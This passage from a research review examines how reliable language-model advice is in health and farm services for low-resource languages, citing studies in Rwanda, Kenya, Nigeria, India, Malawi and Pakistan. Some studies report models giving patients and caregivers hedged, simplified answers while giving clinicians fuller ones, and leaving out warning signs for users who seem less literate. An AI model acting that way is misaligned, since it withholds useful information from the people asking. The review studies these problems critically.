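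In the Japanese results, the same people relied more on replies in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is less of a warning. The developer of a service that translates its answers therefore can't assume that a translated "I think" will make users as cautious as the English original does.

Outside English, Llama 3.1 8B's strong wording was almost no guide to whether an answer was right. In German, 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, the same as its error rate over all questions. GPT-4o's strong wording was somewhat informative. In English, 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all its answers. A small model answering in a low-resource language is probably more like Llama than GPT-4o.

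Leaving out expressions of confidence doesn't solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones, and chatbots usually write plain statements.

### Answers that leave something out

Missing information can be harder to notice than a false statement, because the user has nothing to compare with what they know. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*MIRA*, 2026) tested whether models leave out more information when a question suggests that the user knows little about health. They wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in 72 versions each, varying the language (English or Chinese), formality and signs of health knowledge. Five models answered all 4,320 versions.

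When a question's wording suggested low health literacy, all five models gave less complete answers, leaving out details such as explanations, warning signs and next steps. The answers were still fluent, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. A parent who writes in simple language might get correct advice about a fever without learning when to take the child to a clinic.

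Low-literacy wording raised the score by only about 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the most important content is missing. The choice of model mattered more, with average scores ranging from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese answers were slightly more complete than English ones overall. *MIRA* therefore gives no evidence of a language gap, but it suggests that services for people with little schooling should test questions in their users' own words.

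### Community health workers in Rajasthan

The best field evidence on trust comes from India's accredited social health activists (ASHAs), a group of community health workers. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 ASHAs mock-ups of a chatbot in Hindi and asked whether they would follow its advice. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, they said they would follow 85% of the correct answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On questions where official guidance conflicted with local realities, such as a family's refusal of a hospital birth, they said they would follow 62% of the wrong answers.

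The mock-ups gave the same information in four different voices, which made a large difference:

| Voice | Preference comparisons won | Correct routine advice followed | Wrong routine advice followed | Wrong contested advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow worker's story | 87% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| What most local workers do | 59% | 87% | 57% | 80% |
| Neutral | 36% | 82% | 56% | 53% |
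| Health department | 18% | 90% | 9% | 7% |

The workers liked the friendly voice best but were worst at catching its errors. One worker had never heard the false vaccine advice this voice gave, but accepted it as a possible update because another ASHA had supposedly said the same. The official voice made some workers slow down and compare the advice with their training.

Each percentage of advice followed is based on only about 10 to 20 decisions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the friendly and official voices is too large to dismiss. The workers had also trained on the correct answers, and a patient without that training may have nothing to check official-sounding advice against.

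Official backing can also make people less critical. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that 20 community health workers (ASHAs) in Rajasthan could use for 107 days. Its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one worker trusted it because "whatever the government says is correct". Staff had warned the workers before the launch that the chatbot could make mistakes. But the workers tested it with questions they could already answer, found it reliable and gradually stopped checking its answers. This was reasonable for a chatbot that was usually right, but it made them less likely to catch a rare error.

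Showing users a transcript of what they had said helped some of them notice misunderstandings. When the chatbot replied "I don't know" to a voice message, it included its transcript of the message. Some workers saw that the transcript was wrong and became more careful. One stopped using voice messages for vaccine questions and asked a nurse instead. A service that replies only by voice would need to read the question back so that users could notice such errors.

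### When users reject correct advice

Checking an answer against one's own knowledge, or a colleague's, fails when that knowledge is wrong. The most active ASHA in the Rajasthan trial believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. The chatbot correctly recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse, who supported the mistaken belief, so she rejected the chatbot's answer.

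Such beliefs often come from the treatment people usually get. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended treatments that are common in India but inappropriate for the patient, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the second chatbot.

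For another 100 adults, the team added a sentence about the familiar treatment to the correct advice. For the cold, this sentence explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Preferences shifted towards the correct advice at all levels of education. The participants judged written scenarios and might choose differently when ill, but a correct answer evidently needs to explain why it differs from what the user expects.

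Farmers also judge advice by whether it fits what they know. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) found that users of a WhatsApp chatbot that interprets farm sensor data trusted it more when it gave details about their own land and agreed with their intuition. Local detail would also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Ghana, 36 farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* (2026) strongly agreed that they trusted AI-drafted advice more when they knew an extension officer had checked it. That trust is justified only if the officer has the time and knowledge to find the errors.

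Some users check answers without such help. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) followed 13 young women in Lahore who used a menstrual health chatbot in Roman Urdu for two weeks. The women often checked its answers against Google or with other people. They were college students, and users with less schooling or no internet search in their language would find this harder.

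### Does "consult a doctor" solve the problem?

A standing line advising users to consult a doctor doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. This weakens the case a developer might make that the line makes errors tolerable because a professional will correct them. The line is still easy to add and is sound advice for serious symptoms.

To help users tell which answers are wrong, the line would have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and 95% of both right and wrong answers include the line. Then 95 answers include it, and 19 of those are wrong. The error rate is still 20%, so the line gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

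Caution in an answer may also reflect who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. Many models gave the clinician a consultation-style response but gave the caregiver and patient hedged, simplified advice.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) treats disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" as separate from advice to see a doctor, because that advice doesn't mention the model's limits.

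More disclaimers would probably not help much. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. In an exploratory survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026, *The Transparency Trap*) found that some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. Stronger warnings may not work either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which researchers told people to stay skeptical and check each piece of AI advice, and performance improved in only one.

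Even users who take the advice to see a doctor seriously may be unable to follow it. Many users of the Indian pregnancy service described in *MATRI* (2026) face long journeys, high costs or a shortage of qualified staff. In interviews for *Socheton* (2025), twelve women said they needed permission from a husband or male head of the family before visiting a doctor. Users who do see a doctor may still not have the error corrected. Raghunath and colleagues cite a study of 13 large Indian hospitals in which up to 45% of prescriptions did not follow standard treatment recommendations.

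A warning is more useful if it appears only when an answer is doubtful. The Rajasthan chatbot replied "I don't know" to 16% of health questions, and the workers consulted handbooks, nurses or doctors about the critical ones. These replies also made them trust the chatbot more. But a selective warning depends on the model's confidence estimate, which has the weaknesses outside English described in the previous section.

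## What has been found in health deployments?

Health workers in Africa and India have found language models' advice useful, and doctors who reviewed it have mostly judged it sound. The evidence that this advice makes patients healthier is much weaker. The models in the largest studies also seem to have worked in English, so those results are a poor guide to low-resource languages. The best evidence on a low-resource language comes from Rwanda, where researchers tested models on health workers' own questions in Kinyarwanda.

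### Kinyarwanda questions from Rwandan health workers

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record spoken questions about the kinds of patients they see. The health workers first attended a one-day workshop on describing a case fully, including the patient's age, symptoms and history. Over three weeks they sent in 7,143 recordings. Nurses rejected 1,534 of these for reasons such as poor sound or missing important details, which left 5,609 questions.

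Software transcribed the recordings, and linguists corrected the transcripts and their English translations. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers to most of the questions to simulate an advice line. Five models answered the same questions.

Six senior doctors then rated the answers to a random sample of 524 questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They gave each answer 1 to 5 points on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information, risk of harm and fit with local conditions. The team dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not agree to within one point, leaving 506.

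In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, 3.99. All five models outscored the clinicians, and Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians.

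The 0.15-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much using Kinyarwanda lowers scores. The raters saw 401 questions in English and a different 105 in Kinyarwanda, so one set may have been harder. It is also unclear how well DeepSeek R1 handled Kinyarwanda. The results include it among the four models that answered in Kinyarwanda, but Rutunda and colleagues left it out of a cost comparison because it could not work natively in the language.

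An average can also hide rare, dangerous errors. A drop of 0.15 points could mean that 15 in every 100 answers lost one point, or that about 4 in 100 fell from 5 to 1. The second would be far worse for patients and is more relevant to confident errors.

The questions were cleaner than those a live service would receive. Nurses had removed more than a fifth of the recordings, the health workers had followed instructions to record in a quiet place, and people had corrected every transcript. The small drop therefore applies to clear written Kinyarwanda, and a service that takes calls would also have speech recognition errors. Each model answered a single message and could not ask about a missing symptom. Nobody tested whether health workers would follow the advice.

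The models probably scored higher partly because their answers were longer. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important, and the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured replies. The lead also reflects substance, because leaving out a warning sign is a real fault. But a doctor on the phone can add a detail when the caller asks for it, which the study did not let the doctors do.

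Linguists left 96% of GPT-4o's English translations unchanged, compared with 21% of those from Mbaza MT, a Rwandan translation tool. Pivot translation is therefore a realistic option for Kinyarwanda, at least once the transcript is correct. Because translation adds cost and delay, Rutunda and colleagues suggest that many services might still prefer to work directly in Kinyarwanda and accept slightly worse answers.

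### The cost of expert checking

A model's answer in Kinyarwanda cost 0.44 US cents on average, about a quarter more than in English, because the software breaks Kinyarwanda text into more pieces and providers charge by the piece. A clinician's answer cost $3.80 to $5.43.

Checking the answers would cost far more than generating them. Rutunda and colleagues considered a scenario in which each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day. The study's raters received $9.17 per assessment, and even at a tenth of that fee, expert checking would cost over $13 million a year. Generating the answers would cost about $60,000 at the study's prices.

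A national service would have to check a sample of answers, or pick out the risky ones automatically even though confidence estimates are weak outside English.

### English notes in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health is a private company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its records software that sent a patient's notes to a version of GPT-4 and returned advice to the clinician.

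In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this tool. By then it ran on GPT-4o. The reviewers compared the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

| Finding | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
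| The clinician's first notes contained a safety risk | 547 | 37% |
| The clinician reduced or removed a risk after the model's advice | 118 | 8.0% |
| The model made a harmful suggestion | 115 | 7.8% |
| The clinician adopted all or part of the harmful suggestion | 67 | 4.6% |

The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, so a harmful suggestion could appear in a reply that was otherwise sound. Reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful suggestions a major safety concern and the rest a minor one. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of the 115 and partly adopted 42. Of the 118 improvements, 67 removed the risk and 51 reduced it. The clinic's follow-up found no patients harmed by the model's advice.

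Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful suggestions but, by the team's count, only 22% of the beneficial ones. This suggests that review by a trained person is a weak safeguard, though the comparison probably makes clinicians look worse than they were. When the team rechecked the major cases, most were omissions, which a clinician "adopts" by doing nothing. For example, the model might endorse a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Reviewers also differed in strictness, and one of them contributed 10 of the 37 major cases.

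*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that the clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of those. The ratings cover a longer period and more types of response than the safety review, but they are much too positive to be a useful count of errors. Clinicians also chose the tool's short summary about four times as often as its long consultation, so the long answers favored by the Rwandan raters may not suit a busy health worker.

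Many of the errors came from a lack of local knowledge. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the model recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Its advice on fluids for dehydration sometimes differed from the Kenyan protocol. In the safety review, the model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It also read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A chatbot in Swahili or Kikuyu could make all of these errors and language errors too.

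Agweyu and colleagues do not name the working language, but "FGC" abbreviates an English phrase and the tool's menu options are in English, so the model almost certainly read notes and wrote advice in English. Patients may have spoken another language. *Text, talk, screen*, a review of mobile phone services for cervical cancer in Africa, cites a study in western Kenya in which 61% of women preferred to receive results in Dholuo rather than English or Swahili.

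The study therefore can't show how the model would perform in a Kenyan language, or whether anything was lost when clinicians turned a conversation into English notes. It does give an idea of how often a 2024 model made harmful suggestions when language was not an obstacle, and how many of them a trained reader missed. Having a bilingual clinician write the notes avoids the model's weakness in local languages, but patients who use a chatbot on their own don't have that help.

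### Better notes, but not clearly better care

Penda's next version, introduced in January 2025, ran in the background and interrupted the clinician only when it detected a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

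One reason to be cautious about these figures is that the team came mostly from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the reductions may be inflated because the clinics' error rates were unusually high to begin with and the measure of diagnostic error was not standard. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1, which the study also used as a judge, found larger reductions than the physicians did (19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors), so a developer who relied on the model judge alone would have overestimated the benefit.

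A randomized trial in Kenya then tested whether patients did better. *Large language models for health equity*, from the global health nonprofit PATH, describes this trial and two others of such tools, in Rwanda and Nigeria. The Kenyan results appeared in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly gave 52 of Penda's clinical officers access to the tool, while another 51 worked without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

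The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics.

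The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The notes did improve, with clearly higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them in full. An independent review found no link between the tool and the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare harms.

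A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, suggests one possible reason why notes might improve more than patients' health. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the only provider in a rural clinic. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

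The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the plans those physicians had made.

Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, gave a result similar to that of these physicians, who may have been treating their own plans as the standard. The model's comments led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anemia and urinary tract infections that came back negative. The comments did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

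Part of the problem is that a model has only the information that the health worker has noticed and written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers followed about a third of the comments, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring them closer to the physician's plan.

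These results weaken the case for the tools more than the Rwandan ratings strengthen it, because the Rwandan raters judged written answers to written cases and did not see patients. GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan trial, is now well behind the best available, and a newer model would probably give better advice. But the newer model would still depend on the health worker's notes and on the health worker knowing which advice to take.

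### ASHABot in Hindi

India's ASHAs receive only three to four weeks of initial training. Before the Rajasthan trial of *ASHABot* described in the previous section, field staff from Khushi Baby, the nonprofit that helped build the chatbot, tested it with 374 questions and judged the answers themselves.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 5% |
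| Inaccurate | 9 | 2% |
| "I don't know" | 75 | 20% |

Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The developers corrected these by hand.

Most of the "I don't know" replies came from errors in speech recognition or translation. The translation software rendered "ASHA", the health workers' title, as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. Speech recognition often turned "Antara", an injectable contraceptive, into "Anna". The developers added a small dictionary to fix such mistakes and began giving GPT-4 both the Hindi question and its English translation.

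These language errors mostly led to missing answers instead of wrong ones because *ASHABot* answers only from a doctor-approved collection of documents. If a garbled question matches nothing in the collection, the chatbot gives no answer and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. This protection can fail when the documents also cover the topic that the question was mistaken for, as they may have in the Hindi farm service that confused mushrooms with mosquitoes.

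The 2% error rate is encouraging for a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. But the developers' own testers produced that figure, and Hindi has far more data than most of the languages discussed here. The test also had no comparison with English or with health workers who lacked the chatbot.

### What should the advice be compared with?

Researchers and developers disagree about what counts as good enough. The Rwandan results look slightly disappointing compared with the same model's results in English, but impressive compared with a local doctor's. Another possible comparison is with no advice at all, since many health workers have nobody to ask.

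Comparing a model's performance in a language with its performance in English shows how much worse it does in that language. Developers need this figure to decide whether to translate, change models or collect more data. It also shows whether a public service serves speakers of different languages equally well. But a health worker who speaks only Kinyarwanda can't use the English version, so a gap is a weak reason to withhold the service. Equal performance doesn't prove safety either, because a model that matched its English results could still make harmful suggestions at the rate seen in Nairobi.

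Local clinicians are a more practical standard, and Rutunda and colleagues use it to argue that models could strengthen frontline care. But the advice line in their study was imaginary. Where health workers can call a doctor, the fair test would be a real conversation in which the doctor can ask questions.

The argument for comparing a chatbot with no advice, that an answer that is usually right is better than none, is strongest where help is hardest to get. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), which gives the rationale for the Nigerian trial, points out that rural health workers struggle to get timely information. It cites a study in southern Nigeria in which such workers did well when they could phone a physician. In Rajasthan, one nurse-midwife supervises health workers in several villages and may not know the answers to their questions. The health workers also asked *ASHABot* about sensitive matters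 that they hesitated to raise with a supervisor.

Health workers without a chatbot have other sources of guidance. Community health workers in Rwanda follow a set series of questions, those in Rajasthan have handbooks, and clinicians in Nairobi used to ask a colleague in the next room. Health workers can also refer the patient to someone better trained. In Kano, they said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. If a chatbot's confident error persuades a health worker not to refer a seriously ill patient, the patient is worse off than if the health worker had not used the chatbot.

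The best standard for deciding whether to launch a service is therefore what people would do without it, including whom they would refer. The comparison has to count the cases the advice makes worse as well as those it improves. The Kenyan safety review comes close to this, with 118 risks reduced and 67 harmful suggestions adopted, but it had no group without the tool, and the counts don't reflect how serious each case was.

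The Kenyan trial did have such a group and found no clear benefit to patients, even though the model apparently worked in English. Agweyu and colleagues think the benefit might be larger in clinics with lower standards of care, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. It could also be smaller, since a clinic without a laboratory or a reliable drug supply may be unable to act on good advice.

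PATH's other two trials are closer to the services this question is about, but neither seems to have published results by December 2026. The Rwandan one is a "silent" trial, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). Software records and transcribes real consultations, and a model recommends whether to refer the patient, but the health worker never sees the recommendation. The protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), calls for 800 consultations and an expert panel to judge the referral decisions of both the health worker and the model. This would be the most direct test so far of a model against usual practice in a low-resource language, though it can't show whether health workers would follow the model's advice.

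PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a trial in which 100 health workers in Kano and Oyo states can call a free number from a basic phone, ask a model about a patient and hear its advice. The plan was to cover about 3,000 patients. Medical experts review the transcripts the same day, and if they find unsafe advice, they call the health worker back and arrange to correct the patient's treatment. This protects patients during the trial, but a service without such reviewers could not expect to be as safe.

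## What has been found in farm advice services?

Researchers know less about farm chatbots than about health chatbots. Most farmers who use them are pleased, and agronomists have rated language models' answers to farm questions in English highly. But none of the services covered here seems to have published how often its answers are right in each language, and no completed trial seems to have measured how a chatbot built on a language model affects harvests.

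### Right on one farm, wrong on another

Farming advice often has to fit a single field. Collis and colleagues struggled to write nontrivial test questions for farm chatbots that had one correct answer everywhere. The right advice depended on what the farmer had grown before, how much fertilizer the field had already received, and what the farmer could find and afford.

| What varies | How a true answer can be wrong for this farmer |
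|---|---|
| Variety | The harvest date suits a slow-maturing variety, but the farmer planted a fast one |
| Soil and earlier crops | The dose ignores fertilizer that is already in the field |
| Season | The planting calendar is older than a recent shift in the rains |
| Approved pesticides | The product is legal in one country and banned in another |
| Units | The dose is per hectare, but the farmer measures land in acres |
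| Prices and supply | The fertilizer costs more than the extra grain is worth, or no local shop sells it |

An answer can also go out of date, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). The study is from Digital Green, FarmerChat's developer.

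One of the study's examples shows how an error can lead to a loss for a farmer. The recommended dose for rice is 120 kg of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, per hectare, with half applied 21 days after transplanting and half at 45 days. A farmer with one acre (0.4 hectares) needs about 24 kg each time. Suppose a chatbot says only to apply 60 kg per hectare 21 days after transplanting. This is correct but omits the second dose, so a farmer who followed only this advice would apply half the recommended urea.

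The rice turns greener after the first dose, so the advice seems to work. But without a second dose at day 45, the plants run short of nitrogen as they form grain. The farmer sees the full loss only at harvest, weeks after another dose could have prevented it.

A mistake over units can do the opposite. If "60 kg per hectare" becomes "60 kg per acre", the farmer spreads 60 kg on a one-acre field instead of 24 kg. This wastes money, and rice with too much nitrogen falls over more easily.

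### What farmers think

The broadest survey of farmers covers the AIEP services in Kenya and Bihar. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed about 800 farmers and 20 extension workers (advisers who visit farmers) in early 2025, according to BMZ Digital's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. Farmers rated how likely they were to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The AIEP services had an average score of about 60, compared with 26 for other digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

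A third of the farmers in the survey said that not all of the information was easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. About 30% of the farmers surveyed had a degree from a university, polytechnic or similar institution, a far higher share than among smallholders generally, so a typical smallholder would probably find the advice harder to understand. The main reason farmers gave for not recommending a service was incomplete or irrelevant information. Half of the farmers who had not used the advice said they could not get or afford what it called for.

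None of this measures whether the advice was correct. A farmer who got the incomplete urea answer would probably have given it a good rating that day, because it was quick, clear and specific. Even at harvest, the farmer might not connect the loss with the chatbot's advice.

A more detailed survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), covered 450 randomly chosen FarmerChat users in Kenya. The net promoter score was 63, and 82% called the advice "very trustworthy". But 61% said that most or all of it was new to them, so they had little knowledge to check it against. Only 8 of the 450 mentioned inaccurate information as a problem, and users could report only the errors they noticed.

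These users were also unlike the farmers that such services are most meant to reach. Half had been to a university or polytechnic. Four in five named text search as a useful feature, but only one in five named voice search. One asked for simpler English words, so at least some were reading English. The results may therefore not apply to people who phone in and speak Swahili.

60 Decibels also compared what farmers said they had done with what FarmerChat had told them. The interviewers knew each farmer's questions but not the answers, so they couldn't prompt the farmer. About half of the 450 farmers had done something that matched the advice at least partly. Nobody checked whether the advice was right, but the result shows that if FarmerChat gave a wrong dose, farmers would often apply it. The error could also spread, because 79% had passed on advice in the previous month, and a third of those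 had shared it with more than ten people.

### What agronomists think of the answers

AIEP also had agronomists in Kenya and India judge the answers of several language models. The agronomists helped put together 114 questions in English, choosing some themselves and taking others from 28,896 questions that farmers had asked the services. They wrote a reference answer to each question, then rated the models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and how easily a farmer could act on them.

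The agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is good evidence that leading models know a lot about smallholder farming, but weaker evidence about the services, because the test was in written English, which the farmers mostly did not use. Collis and colleagues say testing other languages was beyond the scope of their work.

Another possible reason the test found no difference between models is that it was too small or too easy to detect one. Collis and colleagues also had a model grade the answers, and its scores were similar to the agronomists' overall. But the two agreed only weakly to moderately on individual answers, so Collis and colleagues recommend a more precise test for comparing models of similar quality.

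### Training a model on experts' facts

Digital Green's fine-tuning study used a stricter test, and the same kind of model did much worse. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The examples came from questions farmers asked FarmerChat. The team grouped similar questions and prioritized the one-fifth of question types that made up 70% of all questions.

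Four agricultural experts then reviewed a model's answers to these questions. They were bilingual in Hindi and English and had 5 to 10 years' experience. They corrected errors and added local details such as approved pesticides and planting dates for Bihar. Two experts independently scored a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled disagreements. This produced 11,966 checked answers, which the team split into 110,723 short facts, about nine per answer.

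The team trained models to list the facts relevant to a question. A second model then turned the list into a friendly reply with safety advice.

To score an answer, the team compared its facts with the experts' facts by meaning. Suppose the experts' answer about urea contains five facts: use 120 kg per hectare, split it into two doses, apply the first at 21 days, apply the second at 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. A chatbot says to use two doses, apply the first at 21 days and weed the field beforehand. It has given two of the five expert facts, so its recall is 40%. Two of its own three facts match the experts', so its precision is 67%. The F1 score combines the two:

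F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is 50%. The advice to weed may be sensible, but it counts against the chatbot because the experts did not mention it. Low precision therefore doesn't mean that the facts the experts left out are false.

The table shows results on 1,197 questions that the team had kept out of training.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
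| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on experts' answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, trained on experts' answers | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on experts' answers | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no extra training | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |

Before training, GPT-4o left out more than 70% of what the experts thought an answer should include. This could be consistent with the high ratings in the AIEP test, which used different questions and asked for an overall judgment. An agronomist may rate a short, correct answer highly even if it omits several useful details, but one such omission would still cause the farmer with the urea to lose grain.

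Training nearly doubled recall for the two OpenAI models, but they still missed about half of the experts' facts. Llama 3 8B, the small open-weight model, hardly improved. In a separate blind comparison of 308 pairs of answers, agronomists preferred the trained GPT-4o Mini to the original 66% of the time, although they could not declare a tie.

More training data did not always help. When the team added machine-generated examples to bring the training set to about 62,000, GPT-4o Mini's F1 fell to 33.0%, below its score with no training. With 130,000 mixed examples, its F1 recovered to 52.7%.

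The trained GPT-4o Mini did best on irrigation, with an average F1 of 61%, and worst on when to harvest, with 45%. For harvesting vegetables, it scored 23%. Singh and colleagues attribute the low harvest scores to how much the right date depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

The result closest to a count of confident errors comes from a test of 200 questions about pesticides, in which the team looked for answers that contradicted the experts. In one of their examples, the correct dose of the insecticide imidacloprid is 0.5 ml per liter of water. If a chatbot gives the dose as 5 ml, a farmer filling a 15-liter sprayer will use 75 ml instead of 7.5 ml, which can damage the crop and contaminate the land.

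Untrained models contradicted the experts on about 6 of the 200 questions, and the trained models with the added safety advice did so on about 3. This difference could easily be due to chance. Doses more than twice the recommended amount were rare, with at most two cases for any type of model. But the questions were in English and did not go through speech recognition or translation, which can change one number into another.

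Singh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing dose or safety warning more dangerous than a slightly inexact recommendation. This is reasonable for the second dose of urea but less convincing for pesticides. A farmer who isn't told a pesticide dose may ask a shopkeeper or read the label, while one who is given a precise but wrong dose may use it without checking.

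The checked answers were in English and Hindi, but the experiments focused on English questions, so the study does not show whether training improved advice in Hindi. The study also does not measure the accuracy of the live FarmerChat service, which answers from retrieved documents, because the team did not compare the trained models with retrieval. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may recall more without extra training.

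### Services in Malawi, India and Pakistan

Other services have published less, and most of their figures measure use or satisfaction. The nonprofit Opportunity International built *Ulangizi*, a WhatsApp chatbot in Malawi that answers in Chichewa or English from the agriculture ministry's manuals. About 150 farmer support agents and government extension agents tried it between February and April 2024, according to the nonprofit's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Opportunity International reports that 95% of users found the chatbot's answers accurate.

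The government agents, who had more expertise, rated the service's accuracy lower than the farmer support agents did. Opportunity International listed expert ratings of the answers as a topic still to be studied. People who tended to use Chichewa were more satisfied than the others (75% against 41%). This doesn't show that the Chichewa answers were better, because even an imperfect answer in Chichewa may be more useful to someone less comfortable in English.

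Babu and Ramadugo (2026) are more open about errors in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, their account of a Telugu phone assistant from Farm Vaidya, the Indian company Ramadugo runs. During development, the assistant sometimes gave incomplete answers or wrong doses, or answered without first asking a necessary question. Babu and Ramadugo warn that a farmer could lose the entire crop because of a wrong pesticide dose.

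The company restricted the assistant to advice from universities and the government and instructed it to ask for missing details. It also collected more than 5,000 local terms that existing datasets lacked. Babu and Ramadugo mention a test set of more than 5,000 questions but do not say how many the finished assistant gets right, so it is unclear how well these changes worked.

*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall accuracy of 97.53% for *Krishi Sathi*, an Indian chatbot whose training covers grapes and onions. This figure combines English and Hindi, so it could hide a weakness in Hindi. The share of queries that the chatbot completed is also exactly 97.53%, so the two figures may measure the same thing.

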